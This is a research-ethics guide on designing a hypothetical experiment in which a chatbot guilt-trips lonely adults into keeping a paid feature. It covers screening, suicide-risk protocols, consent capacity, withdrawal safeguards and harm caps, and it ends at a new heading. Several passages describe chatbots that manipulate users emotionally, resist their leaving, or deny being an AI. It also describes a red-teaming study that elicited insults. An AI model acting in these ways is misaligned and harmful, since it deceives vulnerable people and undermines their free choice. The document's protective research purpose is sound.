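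The invented team should recruit through both befriending charities and adverts aimed at people who already use companion apps, and speak to everyone by phone before they enrol. The charities would reach people with some human contact, and the adverts might reach people with almost none.

### What Prolific allows

Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* permits deception but requires researchers to recruit only people who have said they are comfortable with being deceived, and to debrief everyone, including people who leave early. This opt-in is weaker than authorised deception because people opt in once, for studies in general. Prolific's *What are deception studies* tells them that they won't know beforehand which studies involve deception. The invented team would still need to put its own warning in the consent form.

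The rules on upsetting content are stricter. Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* lets researchers hide a study's purpose until the debriefing, but not the type of content participants will see. Warnings must be specific, and a second filter limits the study to people who accept upsetting material. Researchers who use generative AI must let participants skip tasks without penalty and are responsible for anything disturbing the AI produces. The need for a specific warning is a problem for the invented team, because "messages that try to make you feel guilty" would give away the plea. The team should agree on the wording with Prolific before the study starts.

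The subscription is a bigger problem because Prolific bans interfaces that resemble real financial systems, even if they store no data and participants know they are fake. This rules out a realistic billing page. The team could instead offer a bonus that participants could keep or spend on an extra chatbot feature, then pay everyone the full bonus after the debriefing.

Prolific's filters may also remove many of the people the study is about, because people who have agreed in advance to be both deceived and upset are probably more suspicious and more resilient than most. The team can't avoid this by using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, once the best-known alternative, because Amazon scheduled it to close permanently on 30 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

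### Choosing who belongs and who is too much at risk

When screening volunteers, the team has to decide whether each person belongs to the group it wants to study and whether taking part would be too dangerous for them. Short questionnaires can help with both decisions, but a cut-off that suits one may be wrong for the other.

| Scale | What it covers | Range | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, including thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 0 to 27 | 10 or more suggests major depression |
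| PHQ-4 | Two symptoms of depression and two of anxiety | 0 to 12 | 3 or more on either pair |
| Three-item UCLA loneliness scale | Lacking companionship, feeling left out, feeling isolated | 3 to 9 | 6 or more, by convention |
| Mini-Cog | Remembering three words and drawing a clock | 0 to 5 | Below 3 suggests possible impairment |

These cut-offs identify people who need further assessment, but they don't diagnose anyone. A separate test is needed to establish whether someone can consent, even if they score well on the Mini-Cog.

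The invented team could admit people who score 6 or more on the loneliness scale. Excluding everyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 could remove much of this group, because many lonely people are also depressed. *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* (Wileman, McGuinness and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough comparison from a trial of a self-help programme for people with inflammatory bowel disease. The 752 participants without frequent suicidal thoughts had an average PHQ-9 score of 8.8, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 40% of these people scored 10 or more.

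A higher cut-off makes more sense for exclusion. The team could exclude people who score 20 or more, the usual threshold for severe depression, and phone those who score 10 to 19 before deciding. It should also exclude anyone with frequent suicidal thoughts, whatever their total score. These limits are a matter of judgement, because nobody has established which scores predict a bad reaction to a manipulative chatbot.

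### When an answer reveals suicidal thoughts

Researchers disagree about whether to ask participants about suicide. UMass Amherst's *Suicidal Ideation Response* suggests considering whether the question is necessary, and *What preventive measures should be put in place*, from the University of Geneva's ethics commission (CUREG), recommends removing it from studies that don't directly concern suicide. But the University of Illinois Chicago's *Researchers must carefully consider how to screen participants for suicidality, paper says* describes an argument that anyone who asks about depression is obliged to ask about suicide too.

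Leaving the question out is reasonable for a harmless survey but a bad idea in a study that deliberately upsets people, because the team would lose the clearest sign that someone shouldn't take part. The PHQ-4 doesn't include the question, so it isn't enough on its own for the invented study.

A team that asks participants about suicidal thoughts has to act on the answers. In the trial by Wileman and colleagues, the database alerted researchers when someone reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days or nearly every day. A trained researcher then phoned, asked five questions and rated the risk as low, medium or high. People at low or medium risk received details of charities and advice to see their doctor. If anyone had been at high risk and unable to get to hospital, the researcher would have called an ambulance and stayed on the phone until it came.

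The trial enrolled 780 people, and 41 needed an assessment at some point. One declined, 24 were at low risk, 16 at medium risk and none at high risk. Twelve reported an earlier suicide attempt. All but two wanted information about support, which suggests few resented the call.

This protocol is too relaxed for a manipulation study in two ways. It allowed up to ten working days to make contact, and the researchers didn't respond to people who had suicidal thoughts on "several days", because an earlier study had found that they weren't actively suicidal. Other teams act on any positive answer. In *Collaborative care model versus usual care for people with musculoskeletal conditions*, such an answer leads to a further questionnaire that sorts people by risk. In *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Depressive Symptoms Among Adult Patients With Cirrhosis*, researchers at an Ethiopian hospital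 immediately referred patients to psychiatrists on site.

The stricter rule means more calls. At the start of Wileman and colleagues' trial, 28 of the 780 participants (3.6%) reported frequent suicidal thoughts and another 64 reported them on several days, 92 in total (11.8%). If the invented team screened 600 people to find its 300, and they answered similarly, it would have to call about 70 people instead of about 20. In a lonely sample, even more people might well need a call. The team should still find the staff or screen more slowly, because it is asking people to let a chatbot upset them.

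Everyone who gives a positive answer should see helpline details at once, and nobody who does should start the experiment until a trained person has spoken to them. The team should phone people with frequent suicidal thoughts the same day. *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, tells researchers who recruit in clinics to agree beforehand with clinicians how to handle a positive answer, so that people get care whether or not they join the study. On an anonymous platform, CUREG suggests showing an automatic alert before the person leaves, but the researchers will never know whether they sought help.

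Participants also need to know what could happen as a result of their answers. The University of Arizona's *Research Involving Mental Health Topics* (2026) asks researchers to explain this during consent. A clear explanation may make some people hide suicidal thoughts, especially if they fear an unwanted visit. In the church-based study in *Study protocol for comparing Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment (SBIRT)*, a crisis team goes to the home of anyone who refuses or misses an in-person assessment. The invented team should therefore say which answers lead only to a phone call and which could lead it to contact emergency services.

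### Whether asking about suicide does harm

In a 2015 survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members feared that suicide research might make participants more suicidal.

The evidence mostly contradicts the worry that asking people about suicide harms them. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* combined 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations after people encountered questions or other material about suicide, and that the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. The fall in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence of a benefit, because it comes from comparing people before and after, and people who feel very bad at first often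 feel somewhat better later. But it is evidence against the questions doing much harm.

A randomised trial by Gould and colleagues gives stronger evidence. School pupils who were asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards than pupils who were not asked. Among high-risk pupils, those who had been asked were less distressed, according to *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*.

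Repeated questions also seem safe for most people. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* found no sign that frequent surveys made patients worse, though a few gave negative feedback. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, some participants reported bad effects, but the researchers didn't ask about these until a week or two after the surveys ended, so the participants' memories may have been unreliable.

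None of this research tested what happens when manipulation follows the questions. A participant who has just been thinking about whether she would be better off dead may react badly if a chatbot tells her how much it needs her, so the hypothetical team should screen people at least a day before the experiment.

### Screening by symptoms and screening by diagnosis

Careful screening doesn't guarantee that the people who pass will be fine. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, report one of the few studies to deliberately expose a stigmatised group to harmful AI output. The study, at the South Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from prestigious universities in the capital. Participants had to get chatbots such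 as ChatGPT to insult people like themselves, a form of red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. This wasn't a manipulation experiment, since participants knew they were looking for harmful output and elicited it themselves.

The advert warned that the study might contain offensive content about people's educational backgrounds. Of the 117 people who applied, the researchers excluded seven who showed any sign of hyperarousal on a trauma questionnaire, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and told them where to find counselling. The 20 people they selected worked by video call for up to 45 minutes while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, ready to stop the session. Afterwards, participants completed a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing. They received contact details for free counselling, which they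 could request for a week.

Distress still rose sharply, by about one standard deviation. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend further support. One of them had a pounding heart and accepted the insults instead of contesting them. With only 20 participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Yet 14 participants thought the session was too short, and only one asked to finish early. People can find a task upsetting and still want to continue, so a monitor can't rely on them to ask to stop. Nobody reported lasting distress, but this is only mildly reassuring because the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

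Participants who were more satisfied with their university had smaller increases in distress (a correlation of −0.45). This was an exploratory result in a tiny sample, but it suggests that a team should also ask how sensitive participants are to the specific subject the AI will bring up. For the invented study, the team might ask how attached someone is to a chatbot, or whether a partner has ever used guilt to control them.

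Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, screened mainly by diagnosis. They recruited Australian users of AI companions through Facebook and Reddit, and 102 people spent a week using a companion platform built for the study, then stopped for a week. According to the main text, the researchers excluded people who had serious current mental health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment, but according to the ethics appendix, they excluded anyone with a prior diagnosis. Even so, they classed about 44% of the participants as vulnerable, based on questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

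The researchers grouped participants by how their scores clustered within the sample, so the 44% isn't a count of people who would meet clinical cut-offs. It still shows how many vulnerable people can get through a rule that excludes people by diagnosis. Such a rule can also turn away people who recovered years ago.

Deng and colleagues report that one vulnerable group became more depressed after the week of use ended, but the evidence for this is weak. They give a p-value of 0.04 for the rise, whereas the test statistic beside it, 1.05, corresponds to about 0.29. That group and another vulnerable group were also less depressed at the end of the fortnight than at the start. A clinical psychologist advised the team, and no adverse events occurred, so the study gives little reason to think that its lax screening hurt anyone, although its chatbots weren't trying to manipulate people.

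### Paying participants fairly

Payment becomes an undue influence when it leads people to accept a risk they would otherwise sensibly refuse. Brigham Young University's guidance, *Crowdsourcing Platforms*, warns researchers against this. Some evidence suggests the danger is smaller than people fear. In two hospital trials reported in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly varied how much they offered people to take part, up to $500 in one trial, and found no sign that larger payments made people overlook the risks.

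The conditions for payment may matter more than the amount. Kim, Lim and colleagues paid participants $38 whether or not they finished, so nobody had to endure insults to earn the money. Deng and colleagues paid 40 Australian dollars to people who completed the full fortnight and 30 to those who completed at least six days. Paying more to people who stay longer is a common way to reduce dropout, but in a manipulation study it would give an upset participant a reason to carry on.

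The hypothetical team should pay participants in full, no matter how early they leave. It should also pay everyone for the screening, including those it turns away. Otherwise, a person who needs the money has a reason to deny having suicidal thoughts. The hardest pressure to remove is the wish for company, since some lonely people would join for the conversation even without pay. In the phone call before enrolment, the team should make clear that the chatbot is part of a short experiment and won't be available afterwards.

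### Impostors, AI-generated answers and dropout

Payment also attracts people who pretend to belong to the group. This is a particular problem when the group is rare. Suppose that 5% of a platform's users are lonely enough to qualify, and 3% of the others lie to get in. The share of accepted participants who are genuine is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 64%.

More than a third of the participants would be impostors, even though very few users lied. If manipulation raised harmful choices by 40 percentage points among the genuine participants and by 10 points among the impostors, the team would measure an effect of about 29 points and underestimate the danger to lonely people.

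Some participants may use AI to answer for them. A 2023 Swiss study found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to complete tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, which adds that many workers have moved to other platforms. In a manipulation experiment, researchers could then be measuring how well one AI persuades another. Prolific now checks for AI agents posing as participants. Under its *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, which began in March 2026, it gives researchers credits worth twice the participant's reward when its checks flag an agent. Any agents that the checks miss would remain in the data.

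The best defence against impostors is to hide what the study is looking for. The team can put the loneliness questions in a general survey about daily life, invite people who qualify a week later, and ask the questions again to check that the answers roughly match. The phone call makes it harder for impostors to use an AI. But genuine participants may give inconsistent answers because of poor memory, or use AI because they struggle with writing, so the team should review each case by hand before rejecting anyone.

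Dropout causes a different distortion, because the plea itself may drive people away. Suppose 20 of the 150 people in the manipulative group leave early, and 60 of the remaining 130 keep the subscription. The rate is 46% among those who stayed, but for the whole group it could be anywhere from 40% (60 ÷ 150), if all 20 dropouts cancelled, to about 53% (80 ÷ 150), if none did. The team can narrow this range by asking participants at the start for permission to check whether they cancelled, even if they leave the conversation early.

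### Stigmatising labels and sensitive chat logs

An advert that asks "Are you lonely?" will put off people who are ashamed of being lonely, and a letter about the study might reveal their loneliness to whoever opens the post. "Do you spend a lot of time on your own?" is gentler, although some people who do aren't lonely. The team should avoid suggesting that the study will provide company. Labels can also hurt participants during a study. The KAIST participants became more conscious of the stigma against them and felt that others thought less of their group, although their self-esteem didn't fall significantly.

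Chat logs pose a greater privacy risk than questionnaire scores because people describe their relatives, illnesses and workplaces in conversation. Removing names may not be enough, since a single anecdote could identify someone to a neighbour. Deng and colleagues replaced identities with random codes at collection, linked conversations to questionnaires only through the codes, and kept everything on encrypted university servers. But their AI characters ran on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, so participants' messages also passed through an outside company's servers.

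The hypothetical team should tell participants which companies will process their messages, and arrange for those companies to delete them quickly and not use them for training. It needs participants' phone numbers in case someone is in danger, but it should store them separately from the conversations and let only a few people link the two. It should publish scores and short paraphrases rather than full chat logs, because a lonely person could be badly hurt if an acquaintance recognised her in a conversation with a chatbot she had thought was her friend.

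### What people from the group can add to the design

People who have lived with a problem often notice harms that researchers miss. The KAIST participants objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it through their own efforts. An outsider might have thought this advice kind. A private tutor based one of the tests on how parents in competitive neighbourhoods talk about tutors' universities.

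A team can ask potential participants for advice before exposing anyone to real risk. For *Micro-narratives*, Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built an AI tool to help young people describe difficult experiences. They first had people aged 18 to 20 try it with hypothetical stories. Participants raised concerns about privacy and whether AI could handle sensitive experiences, and the researchers used their suggestions to change the design before a larger study.

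The invented team could recruit several lonely adults and former companion app users as paid advisers. These advisers would read the advert, the chatbot's script and the debriefing, and say what they would find insulting, frightening or confusing. Someone who had left a controlling partner, for example, might have spotted the danger in the line that reminded participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment of past abuse. The advisers couldn't then take part in the experiment, because they would know about the plea.

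People who volunteer as advisers are probably less isolated than many participants, so the team should also do phone interviews with a few people who would never join a panel. The team should agree at the start which changes the advisers can insist on, including removing a line from the script.

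## Obtaining consent from people who may struggle to give it

Advisers can help make a consent form clear, but the team still has to find out whether each volunteer can decide. That will be simple for most of the 300 lonely adults, but harder with someone who has dementia, is 14 years old or is in crisis. Consent also has to last throughout the study, and a chatbot that bypasses people's reasoning may make it harder for them to leave the study.

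### Capacity for one decision at one time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, advise researchers always to name the decision a person can't make, rather than write only that she "lacks capacity". A person with mild dementia might be able to decide about a single interview but not about a drug trial, because riskier decisions call for a higher standard of capacity. She might also be able to consent to rating printed messages for how manipulative they seem, but not to spending two weeks with a chatbot that will mislead her. Some symptoms of dementia get worse in the late afternoon, so researchers should have the consent conversation earlier in the day.

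Capacity has four parts. Understanding means grasping the facts, including that the researchers will mislead participants about something. Appreciation means accepting that those facts apply to oneself. For example, a man may correctly repeat that the chatbot upsets some people but feel sure it won't upset him, because he thinks the team chose it to help him. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences. Expressing a choice means giving an answer and keeping to it long enough for the team to act on it.

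A clear "yes" is weak evidence of the other three abilities. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice about treatment, but only 0.7 for understanding its benefits and risks. General tests of memory and thinking often can't establish whether someone is able to consent either. The review *Assessing capacity to consent for research in cognitively impaired older patients* (2017) concludes that the most familiar one, the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination, is informative only when scores are very low or very high. People who score between about 17 and 26 need an assessment of their ability to make the specific decision.

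### The MacCAT-CR and the UBACC

The best-tested instrument for assessing a person's capacity to consent to research is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). An interviewer explains the study in stages and asks 21 questions, which the researchers rewrite for each study. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. The interview takes about 20 minutes, and the interviewer needs training.

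The MacCAT-CR has no official cut-off, but *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* describes an attempt to find one. The researchers interviewed 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease about an imaginary drug trial. Three psychiatrists listened to recordings of 18 of them and judged ten capable of consenting and eight incapable. The researchers then looked for the scores that best matched those judgements.

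| Part | Questions | Maximum score | Best cut-off | Capable people who passed | Incapable people who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 13 | 26 | 18 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Appreciation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Expressing a choice | 1 | 2 | None | – | – |

These results are promising but imprecise. Seven out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly 100%. The psychiatrists themselves disagreed about four of the 16 people all three assessed.

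The choice of cut-off also matters a lot. With the cut-offs in the table, 23 of the 37 patients fell short on at least one ability, compared with 31 when the cut-offs were based on healthy older people's scores, so eight more people would have lost the right to decide for themselves because of a statistical convention. The researchers warn against using their cut-offs mechanically, since a riskier study would need stricter ones.

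The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is much shorter, usually taking less than five minutes. Its ten questions, again worth up to 2 points each, cover topics such as the study's purpose, its risks and whether people have to take part. The usual pass mark is 14.5 out of 20. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* gives its sensitivity as 89% and its specificity as 100%, which would mean that it passes 89% of people who can consent and nobody who can't.

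That result is probably too good to hold everywhere. The developers tested the UBACC on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) presents it as a way to find people who need a fuller assessment or a better explanation. Other teams have changed the pass mark. The protocol for *SUCCEED Africa*, a study of people with psychosis, sets it at 12 and has researchers use their own judgement as well.

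Someone can also pass the UBACC without understanding something important, since zero on two questions and full marks on the other eight gives 16 out of 20, a comfortable pass. In *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023) asked 130 housebound older adults with cognitive impairment the UBACC questions by phone. Nearly all of them knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 53% could describe a risk, and only 12% accepted that the study might not benefit them. The risks and the possible lack of benefit are two of the most important facts for participants in a manipulation study to understand, so the team should choose a few questions that everyone must answer correctly, whatever their total.

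The hypothetical team can ask all 300 adults a few basic questions and give the MacCAT-CR, a formal assessment of capacity to consent to research, only to those whose answers or low Mini-Cog scores raise a doubt.

### Asking participants to explain the study

Teach-back means asking participants to explain the study in their own words, correcting any mistakes and asking again. Researchers use it less than they should. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported checking people's understanding, but only 35% used teach-back. Most of those who checked did so by asking whether there were any questions, which doesn't reveal things people don't know they have missed.

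*Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process* (Campbell, Susser and colleagues, 2017) shows that a second explanation can help most people who did not understand the first. Nurses in South Africa explained a genetics study to 528 people with schizophrenia and 528 without it, then tested their understanding with the UBACC. At first, 55% of those with schizophrenia and 33% of the others scored below the pass mark. After the nurses went over the mistakes, 7% and 2.5% still scored below it, and all of them passed within two more attempts.

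Some participants may have remembered the right answers, because the nurses repeated the same questions straight after correcting them. But the first scores also varied strikingly with who did the explaining. The average gap between the best and worst nurse was 3.4 points, more than twice the gap associated with schizophrenia. The researchers didn't assign nurses at random, so this doesn't prove that the explanations caused the difference, but some people who appear to lack capacity have probably just had a poor explanation.

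Talking with participants for longer may improve their understanding more than quizzing them does. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent. Longer discussions raised understanding by about half a standard deviation, whereas only one of the three attempts that used quizzes and feedback clearly worked. The paper also cites an earlier review in which only 44% of participants understood that they could withdraw. The invented team should ask each person to explain how she would leave and to show it by pressing the exit button in a practice session.

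### People with cognitive impairment

A person whose capacity is borderline may be able to decide with help, such as written reminders or a friend who takes notes. In England and Wales, the law requires researchers to offer such support. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that people can decide for themselves until someone establishes that they can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough to establish that.

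If a person still can't decide, a researcher in the United States needs consent from a legally authorised representative, as defined by state law. HHS notes that most states have no law specifically about consent to research, so researchers may have to rely on laws about medical treatment. Those laws are a poor fit for a study in which a chatbot misleads someone about money. If the participant regains capacity, the representative's consent stops being valid and the researchers must ask the participant for consent.

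In England and Wales, researchers instead consult someone close to the person, known as a consultee. The consultee advises on whether the person should take part and what she would probably have wanted, according to the Health Research Authority's *Ethics Review Form for Mental Capacity Act (MCA) Studies*. The Act also requires the research to concern the person's condition. Much like the necessity test, it forbids the research if studying people with capacity would be about as effective.

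A representative should try to make the decision the participant would have made, though Largent and colleagues point out that representatives often guess wrong. A representative who has no evidence of what the participant would have chosen should decide according to the participant's best interests. In a manipulation study that will nearly always mean refusing, because the participant gains nothing from it. The team should also tell the representative exactly what the chatbot will do, since secrecy is only needed to keep the participant from becoming suspicious. But the representative's consent doesn't make it safe to deceive the participant.

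People can record their wishes about research while they still have capacity. Someone with early dementia might write that she is happy to help with studies of scams, but not if they involve her family. In the United States, few people write such directives, which aren't legally binding. The Mental Capacity Act gives a refusal more force, because researchers may do nothing that conflicts with a valid advance decision or any other statement the person has made and not withdrawn. Earlier agreement is useful evidence for the consultee, but it doesn't remove the other safeguards.

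The Act also forbids researchers from doing anything to which the person "appears to object", unless they are protecting her from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. She doesn't have to give a reason. US regulations don't require researchers to seek the agreement of adults who lack capacity, though Largent and colleagues argue that a sustained objection should normally be decisive even when her representative consents.

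An objection can be hard to recognise during a conversation with a chatbot. A person with dementia might push the tablet away, stop answering or type "go home" several times. A chatbot designed to keep her talking would respond with another question. A researcher who knows her usual behaviour should therefore sit with her and end the session if she seems unwilling, without first trying to coax her back.

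### Children and adolescents

HHS defines a child's assent as active agreement, so a girl hasn't necessarily assented if she sits down at the computer because her father told her to. Researchers should talk to her without her parents in the room. The paper *because I am something special* describes separate interviews with children and parents about clinical trials, using a version of the MacCAT-CR. The interviews took between 35 and 60 minutes. A participant who reaches adulthood during the study has to give her own consent to continue.

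US rules also limit the risk that parents can accept on a child's behalf. If a study involves more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, it must be likely to produce important knowledge about the child's disorder or condition. The risk can be only slightly greater than minimal, and both parents must normally agree. A study that fails these tests needs special approval from the HHS secretary.

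Being manipulated doesn't benefit a child, so most manipulation studies would have to stay within minimal risk. A board might accept that severe, lasting loneliness is a condition and allow slightly more risk for lonely teenagers. But that argument wouldn't cover a comparison group of teenagers with plenty of friends, so a team comparing the two groups must make the exposure mild enough for both.

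Parental permission protects a child only if the parent is safe to ask. Suppose researchers want to study teenagers who have told a chatbot that they are gay, or that a parent hits them. A permission form that described the study honestly would reveal the secret to the parent. For such cases, HHS allows a board to waive parental permission if requiring it isn't a reasonable way to protect the children, as with victims of abuse or neglect. The children must then be protected in another way, such as by an independent advocate, and the waiver must not break any other law.

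A board can grant this waiver even if the study involves more than minimal risk, but it should be reluctant to remove a parent's protection and add manipulation at the same time. The waiver is better suited to interviews or donated chat logs. A live experiment can usually avoid needing it by recruiting young chatbot users in general and giving them an invented problem to discuss. Parents then learn the subject of the study but nothing about their child's secrets. The researchers should agree with parents beforehand that parents won't see the conversations, and tell the young person what the researchers would have to report, such as abuse or immediate danger. They should also provide the device, because a parent may read messages on a family computer.

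### People in acute distress

Most depressed people can consent. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study in which 22 of 92 people in hospital with major depression had impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Half of those 22 had trouble with appreciation, which is easy to miss. A very depressed woman may understand that the chatbot could hurt her but not care, because she thinks she deserves it. The team should ask her why she is willing to take the risk.

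If distress is affecting someone's decision, the simplest remedy is to wait. *Feasibility of conducting a pilot randomized control trial of a psycho-education intervention*, a Ugandan protocol for people with a first episode of psychosis, lets anyone who scores below the UBACC pass mark for capacity to consent three times return within a week and try again. Some emergency research uses delayed consent, enrolling people first and asking them later. That would be indefensible in manipulation experiments, because participants have no urgent need for the intervention.

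Someone whose mood changes from day to day should consent twice, on different days, and join only if she agrees both times. Researchers can also keep checking that she understands the study. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes a tuberculosis trial in Botswana whose participants took a 20-question quiz every six months. In a study that lasts a fortnight, the team should check before every session.

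### Isolated people

Isolated people may have more to lose than others by leaving a study. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* cites research on Replika, a companion app, whose users received support from the chatbot and also cared about its supposed well-being. A participant who feels this way may stay because leaving seems like abandoning someone.

In a month-long study, researchers instructed a chatbot to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. A chatbot in a study of lonely people should never claim to be human, because a participant who believes a person is waiting for her has an even stronger reason to come back.

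Participants can become attached to the research team too. If a researcher's phone call is the only one a man receives that week, he may put up with an upsetting chatbot to keep the calls coming. The team can remove this pressure by promising to make all the planned calls whether or not he stays in the study. It can also offer everyone an introduction to a befriending charity at the start, so nobody has to finish the study to get one.

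### How manipulation can undermine the right to withdraw

Researchers normally treat a participant's decision to stay as a sign that she still consents, which is reasonable only if she feels free to leave. In the invented study, the plea may affect this decision too, and the team can't tell from the chat log whether she is willing to continue or feels too guilty to leave. Her decision to stay is weaker evidence of consent when the manipulation is more effective.

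People keep talking to chatbots when they want to stop. De Freitas and colleagues found this even in adults who had known one for only 15 minutes. A capacity test such as the MacCAT-CR wouldn't detect this, because a woman could get full marks and still think the chatbot will be heartbroken if she stops talking to it. Valid consent also has to be voluntary, and the chatbot has made her choice less free.

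Participants in authorised deception agree to be misled about part of a study, but this doesn't give researchers permission to stop them leaving. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty. That promise means little if the team's chatbot talks them out of stopping.

No long study could meet a standard of perfect freedom, because people also stay in drug trials to please a friendly nurse. But the nurse, unlike the chatbot, hasn't been instructed to make them feel guilty. A lower standard is enough, in which participants regularly get to decide whether to continue, away from the chatbot and with a reminder of how to leave.

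### A way out that the chatbot can't influence

The screen should always show an exit button outside the chat window. Pressing it once should end the session, with no confirmation message. The participant should also be able to leave by text or phone, in case she can't face opening the app again. The chatbot should receive no information about her decision, so that it can't respond to it.

Some participants who want to leave the study will tell the chatbot instead of pressing the withdrawal button. Separate software should detect phrases such as "I want to stop" and pause the conversation before the chatbot can reply. The participant might only want to cancel the subscription, so the team can then show a plain message asking whether she wants to cancel it, leave the study or carry on. This makes the experiment slightly less realistic, but otherwise the chatbot might respond with its plea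 to keep the subscription when someone is trying to withdraw.

Between sessions, a person should phone each participant. The caller shouldn't be responsible for keeping participants enrolled, and shouldn't be the researcher whom the participant has come to like. The caller could ask, "If the chatbot never found out, would you rather stop?" Someone who says yes is probably staying for the chatbot's sake. The next session should go ahead only if the participant actively agrees to it, so that an unanswered call ends their exposure to the chatbot.

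Participants can also set their own limits before they start using the chatbot. One might ask the team to withdraw her if she loses a night's sleep over the experiment, or name a friend who can raise concerns on her behalf. The team should keep to these limits even if she later wants to continue. This is somewhat paternalistic, but she set the limits herself, and she loses very little by stopping early.

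The number of people who leave each group offers a further check. Suppose that 12 of the 150 people in the neutral group withdraw, but only 4 of the 150 in the manipulative group. The manipulative chatbot could have kept about eight people in the study who would otherwise have left, so the lower withdrawal rate is not necessarily a good sign. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10.4, so the evidence would be weak, but it would still be a good reason to phone the people who stayed.

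### Consent wording for the 300 lonely adults

In this example, each participant talks to the chatbot three times over two weeks. The table outlines a form that uses authorised deception. Its sentences are short because Largent and colleagues recommend writing for a reader aged about 11 to 14.

| Subject | Disclosed in the form | Withheld until the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | This is research on how chatbots affect decisions about money. It is not treatment for loneliness. | The team has told one chatbot to stop people cancelling. |
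| Why we invited you | Your answers suggest that you may have less company than you would like. | Nothing |
| Deception | We will mislead you about some parts of this study. We will explain them at the end. Please say no if you would mind this. | Which parts are misleading |
| What you will do | You will talk to a chatbot three times. A computer will pick one of two chatbots for you at random. | How the two chatbots differ |
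| Money | You will get a $10 bonus and an extra chatbot feature. Unless you cancel the feature, we will take its price out of the bonus. | Everyone will receive the full $10. |
| Risks | The chatbot may make you feel guilty, sad or upset. You may miss it when the study ends, because you can't keep it. | The exact wording of the plea |
| Privacy | We will store your chats, and a named AI company will process them. If we think you are in danger, we will phone you and may contact the emergency services. | Nothing |
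| Leaving | You can leave at any time and still get full pay. Press the red button, or text or call us. You don't need a reason, and we won't tell the chatbot. | Nothing |

The form refers to "some parts" because the team misleads people about the bonus as well as the chatbot, and "one part" would be another false statement. It warns of pressure through guilt so that anyone who has suffered from it can say no.

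After reading the form, each person should explain what the researchers might be hiding, what will happen to the chatbot when the study ends and how to leave early. Anyone who still expects to keep the chatbot as a friend shouldn't join, even if they answer the other questions well.

The team can test the consent form on its advisers, then show them the information left out of it and ask whether any of that would have changed their decision. If several would have refused because of the same omission, the team should disclose that information or redesign that part of the study.

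## Setting limits on harm before the study starts

A person can understand a consent form and still agree to something that hurts her, so the team also needs limits that apply whatever participants agree to. A harm cap is a limit on harm or exposure that the team sets before the study starts, either for one participant or for the whole study. Caps can restrict what participants could lose, what the chatbot may say, how much contact participants have with it, and the total harm expected from the study.

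| Cap | Limit in the invented study | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Participants can lose only the $10 bonus, and only until the debriefing | The team holds the money and never asks for card details |
| Content | No threats of self-harm, no criticism of friends or family, no use of a bereavement | Instructions to the model, and a filter that checks each reply before it appears |
| Exposure | Three sessions of up to 20 minutes, with at most two pleas in each | The server counts the pleas and closes the session |
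| Total expected harm | No more than six expected cases of marked distress | The enrolment system stops assigning people to the manipulative chatbot after 150 |

Software should enforce these limits wherever possible, because a researcher who needs ten more participants to finish a paper may be tempted to loosen them.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with invented stakes

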